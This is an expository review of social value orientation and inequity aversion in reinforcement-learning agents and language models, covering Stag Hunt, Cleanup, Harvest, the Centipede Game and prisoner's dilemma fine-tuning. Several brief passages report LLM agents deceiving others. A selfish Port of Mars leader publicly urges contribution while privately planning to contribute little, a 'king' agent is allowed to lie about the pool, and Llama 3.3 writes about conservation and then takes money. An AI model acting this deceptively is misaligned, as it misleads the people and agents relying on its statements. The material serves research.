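Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) used a grid version of Stag Hunt with the same payoffs that Madhushani and colleagues used. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and earned about 60 points as a team, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hares and earned about 20. But when a partner behaved unpredictably, the stag hunters lost much of their reward and the hare hunters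 lost little.

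## Agents that value equality as well as others' reward

At 45°, the weighted-sum reward in a two-player game is highest when the players' total is largest, however they divide it. Many people who count as prosocial on a questionnaire would object to a very uneven division. The Triple Dominance Measure cannot detect this objection, because its prosocial option has both an equal split and the largest total.

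In Van Lange's integrative model (1999), a person's orientation consists of separate weights on their own outcome, the other's outcome and equality between the two. Prosocials give positive weight to the other's outcome and to equality, so they want a large total and an equal division of it. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008) puts more emphasis on equality. In an anecdotal example, it attributes the choice of a low standard, "class C", to a wish for an equal standard.

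Prosocials differ in how much they favour equality over the largest total. On the Slider Measure's optional questions, 29 per cent of them consistently chose the largest total, the most common preference. The others were spread across the range, and those who leaned towards equality varied more than those who leaned towards the total.

*Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?* (Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer, 2006) found that individualists demand equal outcomes as much as prosocials do when people's outcomes depend on each other. It suggests that fairness norms may override a person's orientation. This could help explain why individualists and competitors in Pletzer and colleagues' review cooperated mainly when they expected others to cooperate, since a purely selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would not cooperate even then.

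### Why one weight is not enough

Suppose someone prefers 5 points each to 8 for themselves and 3 for the other person. They also prefer 5 points each to 3 for themselves and 8 for the other. These are ordinary choices for a person who likes equality, but no orientation angle can produce both, because an angle sets a single weight on the other's points relative to one's own. In the first choice, they give up 3 points to give the other person 2, so they must value the other's points at more than 1.5 times their own. In the second, they gain 2 points and the other person loses 3, so they must value the other's points at less than two-thirds of their own.

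An angle doesn't fully capture a preference for equality, because it gives the other person's points the same weight whoever is ahead. Someone who likes equality values those points more when ahead and less, or even negatively, when behind.

### Penalties for being behind and ahead

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used such a preference to explain a puzzle. People often free-ride on others' contributions, but when they can punish free riders, cooperation becomes stable, even though punishing is costly. Fehr and Schmidt showed that this makes sense if some people care about equity. For two people, their formula is

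value = own points − α × points behind − β × points ahead

In a larger group, a person adds up the gaps with everyone else and divides by the number of other people. The table applies the formula to the choices above, with α = 1 and β = 0.7.

| Own points, other's points | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 8, 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3, 8 | 5 | 0 | −2 |

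The equal split now wins both times. In effect, this person has two orientation angles: 66.8° when ahead and −26.6° when behind.

If Van Lange's model measures inequality by the gap between two people's points, it is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with the weights rearranged. Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is usually larger than β, so most people mind being behind more than being ahead. But in this version of Van Lange's model, anyone who gives positive weight to the other person's outcome must mind being ahead more than being behind.

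In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the person in the table should make the same move they expect from the other player. They should cooperate with a cooperator because they value mutual cooperation at 3 and defecting at 1.5, and defect against a defector because they value mutual defection at 1 and cooperating at −5. No fixed angle implies this pattern of choices.

### Inequity aversion in learning agents

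Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to games that last many steps. As McKee and colleagues later did, the researchers compared rewards smoothed over time, because agents rarely pick apples at the same moment:

smoothed reward = γλ × previous smoothed reward + new reward

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and λ helps set how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ were 0.9, the reward from an apple would still count for 0.35 of its original value ten steps later. Each agent could see everyone's smoothed reward.

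Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. An agent incurs a penalty at every step until a gap in rewards fades, so the total penalty is larger than it would be in a single choice with the same values. With γλ at 0.9, an apple that put an agent 1 point ahead of everyone else would bring penalties totaling 0.5, rather than 0.05.

The agents trained in groups of five in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick every apple in an area. Agents could fine each other, as in McKee and colleagues' 2020 experiment.

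| Game | Penalty for being ahead | Penalty for being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, with two agents doing most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Larger improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, because this produces apples for the others. An agent that is behind can fine those ahead of it, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, and agents are discouraged from picking too many because they are fined as they do it. Agents there lost much of their reward to fines, so they benefited less than the number of apples saved suggests.

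The penalty for being ahead worked in Cleanup only when most or all of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit those that did.

Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion helps because it penalizes an agent as soon as overpicking puts it ahead of the others. The harm to the group comes much later, which makes its connection to overpicking hard to learn. To test this explanation, they delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the timing of the penalties mattered, and not just their size.

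More direct tests of these preferences used games where two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Selfish agents never benefited from pressing it, and learned not to. Agents penalized for being ahead gave apples away, even from their own supply. Agents penalized for being behind destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained none themselves. A competitive agent would do the same, so this result alone does not show a preference for equality.

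### A combined preference for generosity and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality. Their paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries a notice for a conference in May 2022. Its comparisons are correspondingly old: a standard learning algorithm from 2016 and the inequity-averse agents from 2018. For two agents, the formula is

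value = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α measures selfishness and is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's α. An agent with α = 1 cares only about its own reward, and one with α = 0 cares only about the other's. The curvature ρ, which can be at most 1, determines how strongly inequality lowers the value. The next table shows the value of three ways to divide 10 points when α = 0.5.

| ρ | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 | 10 and 0 |
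|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Approaching 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Approaching −∞ | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In Wei and colleagues' formula, an agent ignores inequality at ρ = 1, where the formula becomes an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the value approaches a weighted geometric mean, which already penalises inequality heavily. Wei and colleagues write that agents with ρ = 0 ignore inequality, but this contradicts the formula. In their experiments, rewards became more equal as they lowered ρ from 1, which is consistent with the formula.

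Even with a low ρ, an agent may prefer an unequal split. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent with these values dividing a fixed total would keep only 26 per cent. Its preferred share approaches half only as ρ approaches −∞.

Under this formula, unlike Fehr and Schmidt's, an agent never prefers the other to have less. An agent that is behind still values the other's gains, but less than it would if it were ahead. It therefore has no reason to fine a richer agent just to narrow the gap, which fits Wei and colleagues' observation that their agents tended not to punish free riders.

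### Future returns and negative rewards

Hughes and colleagues compared what agents had recently earned. Wei and colleagues instead applied their formula to each agent's return, the discounted sum of its rewards from the current step onwards. An agent that cleans the river while its partner picks apples may be behind so far, but the formula counts the later rewards that cleaning can bring both agents. However, it does not count earlier inequality, so an agent that is already far ahead has no reason to make up for its lead.

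Wei and colleagues describe these as expected rewards. In training, however, the program calculates them from the rewards that followed in recorded episodes, so the agent does not have to predict its partner's rewards explicitly.

Fines can make a return negative, and the formula does not work for negative numbers when, for example, ρ = 0.5, because they have no real square root. Wei and colleagues therefore apply it to gains and losses separately and subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. As a consequence, the formula gives a higher value to equal gains than to unequal ones, but does the opposite for losses. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, a loss of 5 points each has a value of −5, while a loss of 10 points for one agent and none for the other has a value of only −0.3. The effect was probably small by the end of training, because the agents soon learned not to fine each other.

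### Results against selfish and inequity-averse agents

The main test used pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Wei and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times. The table gives the pair's average points per 1,000-step episode, how evenly the two shared the cleaning (from 0 to 1), and the number of runs in which both cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

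| Agents' reward | Points | Evenness of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined preference | 310 | 0.74 | 9 |
| Average of both agents' points | 180 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Own points only | 120 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.22 | 2 |

Agents rewarded for the average cleaned almost as much as those with the combined preference, but one agent did all the work and the pair earned 42 per cent less. Equality of points was 0.77 for agents with the combined preference, 0.60 for inequity-averse agents and 0.34 for selfish agents. The inequity-averse agents became more equal mainly by sharing apples, not by cleaning more. When the beam always worked, both agents with the combined preference cleaned in only six of the ten runs, so theưpreference's advantage in sharing the work depended partly on the game's difficulty.

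Wei and colleagues searched for good values of α and ρ in each game but report no similar search for the inequity-averse agents, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

In Harvest, pairs with the combined preference earned 720 points, against 580 for agents rewarded for the average, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. But the researchers trained every method with the same single random seed, so this is much weaker evidence than the ten runs in Cleanup. Equality was also a poor measure of success. Selfish agents scored highest on equality, at 0.99, because both stripped the apples.

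### What each parameter changed

Wei and colleagues then varied one parameter at a time. In Cleanup, with ρ fixed at 0.6, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.1 made agents clean more and, at first, share the work more evenly. When α was very small, equality and the sharing of work both fell sharply. McKee and colleagues' altruists had similarly divided into workers and earners. With α fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 barely changed total cleaning but made both the work and the rewards more equal. Concern for the other agent seems to determine how much work gets done, while concern for equality determines how the agents divide it.

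In Harvest, lowering α prevented agents from stripping the apples late in training. Lowering ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in groups of five, and even lowering it to −10 only partly solved the problem. One would expect this if agents can easily earn equal rewards while all of them overpick.

### The cost of a second parameter

A second parameter lets a model describe choices that an angle cannot, but it requires more evidence. In the earlier example, a person who prefers 5 points each to 8 and 3 must have a β above 0.6. Preferring 5 each to 3 and 8 gives no information about α, because even someone who does not mind being behind would rather have 5 points than 3. To measure α, a researcher needs another question, such as whether the person would accept 2 points each instead of 3 and 8, which only someone with an α above 0.2 should do.

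Adding a second parameter to an agent increases the number of training runs needed to tune it. Testing five values of one parameter with ten runs each takes 50 runs, while testing every combination of five values for two parameters takes 250. The results may not apply to another game. Wei and colleagues chose a ρ of 0.2 for Cleanup and 0.6 for Harvest, and Hughes and colleagues found that the two games needed different penalties. A designer who does not know what kind of dilemma an agent will face therefore has little basis for choosing the values in advance.

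## Giving language models a human orientation

Designers give a reinforcement-learning agent its orientation through the reward, but they can give a language model one in words, as part of its prompt. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They told each model to act in keeping with real people's answers to the Slider Measure, then compared its play in a turn-taking game with those people's play.

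### The Centipede Game

In the Centipede Game, players A and B take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever stops the game gets three-quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody stops in six turns, the game ends and both players get either nothing (the zero ending) or 140 points each (the fair ending), depending on the version.

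| Step | Player to move | Points for stopping: mover, other | Passing is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 11.3° |
| 2 | B | 60, 20 | 23.2° |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 29.1° |
| 4 | B | 120, 40 | 32.5° |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 34.7° |
| 6 | B | 180, 60 | 26.6° (fair ending only) |

For steps 1 to 5, the last column applies the angle formula to a player who expects the other to stop on the next turn. At step 6 with the zero ending, everyone except an extreme competitor should stop, because passing leaves both players with nothing.

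Two selfish players can reason back from the last step, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. B will stop at step 6, so A should stop at step 5, and so on back to step 1, where A stops with 30 points and B gets 10. Both would have earned more if either had stopped at step 3 or later.

Passing can also be selfish, though. A loses 10 points by passing at step 1 if B stops next, but gains 60 if B passes and A then stops at step 3. A selfish player should therefore pass at step 1 if the chance that B will pass is above one in seven. At step 3 that chance must be above about 45 per cent. An early pass may be better evidence of what a player expects than of their orientation.

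### How people played

The human data come from an earlier experiment, reported in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), with 164 people recruited for the zero ending and 162 for the fair ending. Everyone answered the Slider Measure, then played two rounds for money, each with a different partner.

With the zero ending, games stopped most often at the second and third steps, and the chance that a player would stop rose by about 12 percentage points per step. With the fair ending, many games stopped at the first or second step, and many others reached the equal split. After the first two steps, players stopped only about 20 per cent of the time. They also became more patient with practice, as the share of games that ended at the first step fell from 30 per cent in the first round to 15 per cent in the second.

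Orientation made a modest difference. Games ended at step 2.92 on average when neither player was prosocial, 3.20 when one was and 3.43 when both were. In games with the zero ending, people who stopped at their first opportunity typically scored about 4° lower on the Slider Measure than those who passed at least once. With the fair ending, the difference was about 3°. Saponara and colleagues treated this part of their analysis as exploratory. They always gave the Slider Measure before the game, so answering questions about sharing may have affected how people played.

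### How the models played without a profile

The eight models were four GPT models from OpenAI, two Qwen models from Alibaba, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 4. For each step, the prompt described the game and the passes so far and asked for one of two letters, X to stop or Y to pass. Saponara and colleagues then read off the probability the model assigned to each letter, which gave them a stopping probability for all six steps, even those the model would rarely reach in a real game.

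GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen model almost always stopped at most steps. GPT-5.1 always passed with the fair ending, and with the zero ending it became likely to stop only in the second half of the game. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always stopped from the third step on. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have made the newer model less eager to please, but they did not test this.

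The choice of model affected play more than the choice of ending did, but the ending strongly affected how people played. A researcher who used one of these models to plan a human experiment could therefore have concluded that the ending hardly matters. Most models were also much more predictable than people at any given step.

### Playing with people's answers

The human participants gave 56 different sets of answers to the Slider Measure. Saponara and colleagues put each set into the prompt in turn, recorded the model's stopping probabilities, and averaged them, weighting each set by how many participants gave it. They measured error as the average gap between the model's and the participants' stopping probabilities across the six steps.

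| | Zero ending | Fair ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without a profile | 32 points | 46 points |
| Average error with the profiles | 24 points | 28 points |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |
| Models closer to people than a coin flipper | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The lowest errors, about 10 points, came from the larger Qwen model with the zero ending and GPT-5.4 Mini with the fair ending. But with the zero ending, the other six models, even after receiving the profiles, matched people less closely than an agent that stopped with probability one-half at every step.

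A coin flipper does well partly because of how the error is measured. If 40 per cent of people stop at some step, a coin flipper is off by 10 points, while a model that always stops is off by 60. With the zero ending, people's stopping probability rises steadily through the game, so it is never very far from one-half for long. With the fair ending, it stays near 20 per cent, and a coin flipper is off by about 30 points at most steps. The coin flipper's success is therefore better evidence that the models were extreme than that people stop at random.

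The method of averaging may also have made the models look less accurate than they were. Each profile had the same weight at every step, but in a real group the people most inclined to stop are gone by the later steps. Suppose half of the players stop at their first chance and half never stop. Players would then stop half the time at steps 1 and 2 and never after that, but averaging with constant weights gives 50 per cent at all six steps. This could explain some of the remaining error with the fair ending, where the models' answers depended more on the profile.

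### Higher angles and later stops

For each step, Saponara and colleagues also fitted a curve relating the angle in the prompt to the probability of stopping. The curves combine all eight models. The next table gives their values at two scores common among the human participants, 8° (an individualist) and 37° (a prosocial).

| Step | Zero ending, 8° | Zero ending, 37° | Fair ending, 8° | Fair ending, 37° |
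|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A higher angle makes stopping less likely everywhere except at step 6 with the zero ending. The exception makes sense, since stopping there is better for both players. Stopping also becomes more likely as the game goes on, apart from step 4 in both versions and step 6 with the fair ending. This mostly agrees with the thresholds in the first table, which rise from step 1 to step 5 and then fall at step 6 with the fair ending. (The thresholds can't predict exact rates, because Slider scores only roughly match angles in the formula.)

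The profiles therefore changed the models' answers systematically, but the models seem to have exaggerated the effect of orientation. Human pairs with two prosocials ended their games about half a step later than pairs with none. Based on the models' curves, two players at 37° would end about 0.7 steps later than two at 8° with the zero ending, and about 1.2 steps later with the fair ending. The comparison is rough because it treats the eight models as one average player, while the human figures group people by type.

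Even at 37°, this average player stopped too often when the game had the fair ending. Two such players would reach the equal split in about 10 per cent of games. Among people of all orientations, the fair ending raised the share of games that got to the end by 24 percentage points.

Saponara and colleagues compared the models with people only as a group, although the experiment had recorded each person's Slider answers and moves. A model could match the group's average and still be wrong about what individuals did. The researchers could run a stricter test on the same data by predicting each person's play from their own answers and comparing the result with a prediction from the group average alone.

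### What the prompt gave away

Besides the six answers, the prompt stated the resulting angle, named the type ("prosocial", for example) and told the model "you must act accordingly" in other tasks. A model could follow this instruction without inferring anything from the answers. As in Morton Deutsch's experiments, the fact that an instruction changes behaviour does not show that a questionnaire can predict behaviour.

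A second version of the prompt asked the model to act as an expert and predict what a participant with these answers would do. It gave similar results, so the improvement does not depend on telling the model to take on the role. But this version also named the type and stated that the participant would act on it.

To find out which part of the prompt matters, researchers could leave out the name and the instruction, or attach the wrong name to a set of answers. They could also look for a jump in behaviour at 22.45°, where the name changes from individualist to prosocial. If a model behaves very differently at 20° and 25° but similarly at 25° and 30°, it is responding to the name. The smooth curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted would hide such a jump.

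Some of the models also had trouble with the comprehension test that people had to pass before playing. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen model each had less than a 23 per cent chance of answering every question correctly, while most of the others were above 97 per cent. The researchers kept all eight models in the study. GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the two models that beat the coin flipper with the zero ending, and it came closest to people with the fair ending, but given its trouble with the test, this success is hard to attribute to a good grasp of the payoffs.

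The researchers switched off the models' reasoning because they needed the probability of the first letter of the answer. Reasoning here means the intermediate text that many recent models generate before answering. Switching it off may have made the comprehension test harder and favoured simple associations, such as between "prosocial" and passing. With reasoning on, a model could compare the payoffs at each step, but it might also recognise the game and give the textbook answer, which is to stop at once.

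The researchers could also use only models that let them read off probabilities, and none of the eight was among the strongest available by October 2026. Stronger models are not necessarily more like people. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 played very differently even though the same company released them within six months of each other, so researchers need to repeat this kind of test for each new model.

### The models' own scores

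Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the Slider Measure without any profile. On average, the models scored higher when predicting a participant's choice than when choosing as a participant. Most shifts were small, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their usual order.

Reversing the order of the nine options in each question also changed the scores. They fell on average, notably for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano, but rose for GPT-5.4. A person who cared only about the points would give the same answers in either order.

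The average scores all lay between 8° and 37°, which are both common human scores. This is only weak evidence that the models resemble people, because random answers to the Slider Measure tend to produce scores in the same range.

The scores also did not predict how the models played the Centipede Game without a profile. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to be above about .7 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. In human studies, the correlation between orientation and cooperation is only about .3. The instability of the scores is better evidence that they don't measure a lasting preference than this null result is.

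A language model can act on an orientation it does not have because it learns from a vast amount of text in which generous people mostly do generous things and selfish people don't. If the prompt describes a generous person, passing becomes a more likely continuation. Without a description, the prompt doesn't specify whose choice the model is predicting, and details such as the order of the options have more influence. Similarly, a novelist can write a convincing miser and a convincing saint, and we can't infer from either character how the novelist would divide the money.

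A model's own score may not matter much when the model is used to simulate people, as long as it responds correctly to the description it is given. The score matters more when a company wants to know how a model will treat others' interests in its ordinary work, where nobody has told it which orientation to act on.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar instability with other models and games. They asked models that anyone can download to divide a fixed sum between themselves and another party. Most offered a nearly equal split, even when the other party could not reject it. Estimates from Fehr and Schmidt's formula suggested that the models' choices showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people's choices typically do in experiments.

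When the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models allocated more to themselves. Switching between the first and third person also changed their answers systematically. Cook and colleagues point out that companies train models to give answers that people approve of, and this training may favour fair-looking choices whenever a task resembles sharing. If so, the equal splits depend on the model classifying the task as a test of fairness.

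They also found that telling a model to answer as a person with a certain social background had only a limited effect, especially in newer models. This is compatible with the Centipede Game results, because a person's social background is a poor guide to how they share money. Saponara and colleagues instead told the model exactly how the person had shared money and what type of person that made them. The comparison suggests that a profile works best when it describes behaviour close to what researchers want to reproduce, which also makes success less surprising.

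### Assigned angles in Port of Mars

Other researchers have given whole groups of language-model agents different orientations. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) uses the game Port of Mars, in which five settlers divide their time between maintaining a shared base and collecting resources for their own projects. If the base collapses, everyone's points fall to zero. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn them points at the base's expense.

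All five players used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt explained social value orientation and assigned one of five angles, from −15° to 60°. The table compares the players at the two extremes.

| Angle | Average points | Time spent on the base per round | Dirty cards used when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 10 | 3 blocks | 60% |
| 60° | 4 | 7 blocks | 20% |

The assigned angles clearly affected behaviour. Yet 81 per cent of the groups survived all nine rounds, significantly more than in recent human experiments. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a cooperative tendency that the prompt cannot fully override, or that the groups survived because they held a meeting every round. Without the meetings, survival fell to 71 per cent, so communication explains part of the result.

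The choice of angles may explain another part. Every group included a player at 60°, who counts as an altruist, and altruists are very rare among people. Groups tended to fail when the players with high angles spent less on the base. Even a selfish player loses everything if the base collapses, so the −15° player's contributions are not good evidence of a cooperative tendency. To test for such a tendency, the researchers would need to give the model the same mix of orientations as a human group and compare how often the model's group and the human group survive.

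Another of their tests suggests that personality descriptions can exaggerate differences between people, as the profiles seem to have done in the Centipede Game. Players whose prompts described one of four cultural outlooks spent between 13 and 34 blocks of time on the base. People with the same four outlooks did not differ significantly in the time they spent on it.

### Leaders with an orientation

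Slumbers and colleagues also made one of the five players the leader. Groups survived less often as the leader's angle increased, and did worst under leaders at 30° and 60°. The −15° leader told the group that the base must come first but privately planned to contribute as little as possible. The researchers think such leaders got others to contribute more. A generous leader had less to add because it was already contributing nearly as much as it could.

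Selfish leaders did far worse in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). In this study, agents harvest a shared resource that regrows after each cycle, and a leader proposes a policy for the group. The next table gives results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with one permanent leader over at most six cycles. With a full stock and average regrowth, each agent can take 6.25 units per cycle without depleting the resource.

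| Leader | Leader's harvest per cycle | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Individualist | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Competitor | 34.7 | 1.1 |

The difference probably comes from how much harm one agent can do. The competitive leader took about a third of the full stock in a cycle, and persuasion could not make up for that loss. In Port of Mars, the leader's angle did not change the mix of orientations in the group, which always included two generous players to maintain the base.

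In other groups, agents with no assigned orientation voted each cycle for one of four candidates with different orientations. Altruists and prosocials won most of the votes, and competitors often got none. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups with no leader and harvested 55 per cent more in total.

Elections do not fully explain this, because the candidates harvested too. In each election group, candidates replaced half of the neutral agents. At least one candidate was prosocial, and prosocials and altruists generally took less than the sustainable amount. A fairer comparison would keep the same eight agents and remove only the vote and the policy. Among the GPT-4o groups, those with a permanent prosocial leader also harvested more than those with elections (221 units compared with 179). Elections are more useful when nobody knows the candidates' orientations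 in advance.

### Orientations that change or that nobody assigned

A fixed angle leaves no room for changes in how an agent treats others. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, therefore recalculated the angle at every step of simulated life in a school, a workplace and a family. A language model scores how well eight of the agent's desires are satisfied, estimates the same for others, and takes the angle from the ratio:

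angle = arctan(others' satisfaction ÷ own satisfaction)

If the angle leaves the range for the agent's personality, the program changes the prompt to steer the agent back. Lin and colleagues report that these agents behaved more naturally and more like humans than agents built with other methods.

This angle measures how well off the agent is compared with others, not how much it cares about them. A selfish agent that is much less satisfied than others could score as an altruist. The target-angle penalty in the 2020 reinforcement-learning study also used a ratio of outcomes, but those outcomes were points in a game. Here the program has to add a constant to both satisfactions to keep them positive, and the choice of constant affects the angle. Suppose an agent's own desires are exactly met and others fall short by an average of 3 points. With a constant of 5, the angle is arctan(2 ÷ 5), or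 21.8°, which the Slider Measure would class as individualist. With a constant of 10, it is arctan(7 ÷ 10), or 35.0°, which is prosocial. Because both satisfactions are kept positive, the angle is never negative, so no agent can score as a competitor.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) looked for an orientation in the reasoning that models wrote while sharing a pool of money, instead of assigning them one. Four agents could take money from the pool, and whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to a limit. In some versions, one agent moved last and had extra power. A "boss" could take no more than the others, but a "king" could take everything left. In the last version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

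Two people labelled each of 360 samples of reasoning from six models as prosocial or individualistic. They agreed closely (kappa = .86). The table shows how often the agent in power reasoned prosocially.

| Model | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 25% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten samples, but the change in GPT-5 is large. The model and the game's payoff formula stayed the same, so the label seems to depend on the role as well as the model. Estimated angles for human drivers also changed depending on who had the right of way.

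The reasoning is also an unreliable indicator of motives. Llama 3.3 sometimes wrote about conserving the pool and then took $60 from it. GPT-4o's restraint as king could reflect either selfishness or generosity. If the others leave $60, a king who takes it all earns $20 and destroys the pool, while a king who takes nothing earns $15 and the pool holds $120 in the next round. A selfish king should therefore hold back until the end. In a run that Borah describes, GPT-4o took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last.

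## Training and testing language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Assigning an orientation in a prompt does not change the language model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of new tasks, so that the behaviour persists across prompts.

### Rewarding points or obedience to a rule

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and compared four reward functions. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 against either a tit-for-tat program or another learning model.

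| Reward | What the agent receives each round |
|---|---|
| Own points | Its own payoff |
| Sum | Its own payoff plus the partner's |
| Rule | A penalty for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise nothing |
| Own points and rule | Its own payoff, minus the penalty when it breaks the rule |

The players' payoffs sum to 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 2. This sum is the weighted-sum reward at 45°, apart from its scale. But cooperating gives the higher reward at any angle above 18.4° in this game, so training on these payoffs alone can't teach a model to have an angle of 45° rather than 20° or 80°. A model could earn the full reward by always giving the answer that stands for cooperation, without using the payoffs.

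The rule depends on the actions of both the agent and its partner, not on their points. When the agent defects and its partner cooperates, the agent gets 4 points and the partner gets none. The rule penalizes the agent for this defection if the partner also cooperated in the previous round, but not if the partner defected then. Because the points are the same in both cases, no orientation angle could treat them differently.

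The rule also doesn't determine how to treat a defector, since both moves then bring a reward of zero. Adding the agent's own points to the reward settles this, because defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in any single round. An agent that considers only the current round should therefore defect after its partner defects, and cooperate after its partner cooperates if the penalty is above 1. This strategy is tit-for-tat, and here it results from self-interest and a single prohibition, without concern for the partner's points.

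The agents mostly learned what they were rewarded for. Those rewarded for their own points learned to defect, those rewarded for both players' combined points learned to cooperate, and those rewarded for following the rule learned not to defect against cooperators. Tennant and colleagues also trained some agents on the selfish reward first and then on a moral one, which could undo the selfish strategy.

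They then tested the agents in four other games, including Stag Hunt and Chicken, and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. Chicken is a useful test of whether an agent has learned to maximise the total payoff or merely to cooperate. With the payoffs that Madhushani and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 6 points in total, while a cooperator and a defector earn 7, so an agent that maximises the total should defect against a cooperator.

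An agent might also have learned to repeat a particular word. To check this, Tennant and colleagues tested the agents with new names for the moves, with the names swapped, and with the options in a different order. Swapping the names is an especially strict test, because an agent that only repeats the old word for cooperating will then defect.

### Training on worked examples

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate written examples instead of giving it a reward. Before this training, they compared the model with 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The table gives cooperation rates averaged over six sets of payoffs, and includes the two models they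 later fine-tuned.

| Player | Moving first | Replying to cooperation | Replying to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, trained to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, trained to be moral | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The untrained model, GPT-4o, cooperated far more than people did and hardly responded to the payoffs. Across the six sets of payoffs, people answered cooperation with cooperation 15 to 50 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Two smaller OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

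No single orientation angle fits GPT-4o's choices. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 45 points so that the other player gets 35 more, which is worthwhile only if the first player's angle is above 52.1°. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 5 points so that the other gets 75 more, which is worthwhile at any angle above 3.8°. GPT-4o cooperated with 90 per cent of cooperators and 2 per cent of defectors, so its angle would have to be both above 52.1° and below 3.8°.

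A dislike of being ahead fits better. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula that includes Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being ahead and for being behind. They estimated the penalty for being ahead at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, and the penalty for being behind at 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people. Leaving out a small third term, GPT-4o's estimates give angles of about 57° when it is ahead and −2° when it is behind, compared with 18° and −8° for people. The researchers warn that the estimates summarise the model's choices and don't reveal its real preferences.

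For the training, Lu and colleagues used two formulas. The self-interested agent maximises its own expected points. The moral agent maximises

value = (1 − κ) × expected own points + κ × own points if the other player used the same strategy

with κ set to 0.5. The second term represents the question "what if everyone acted as I do?", which the economists Alger and Weibull adapted from Kant's ethics. Both agents were to assume that other players behave like the average person in the human experiment.

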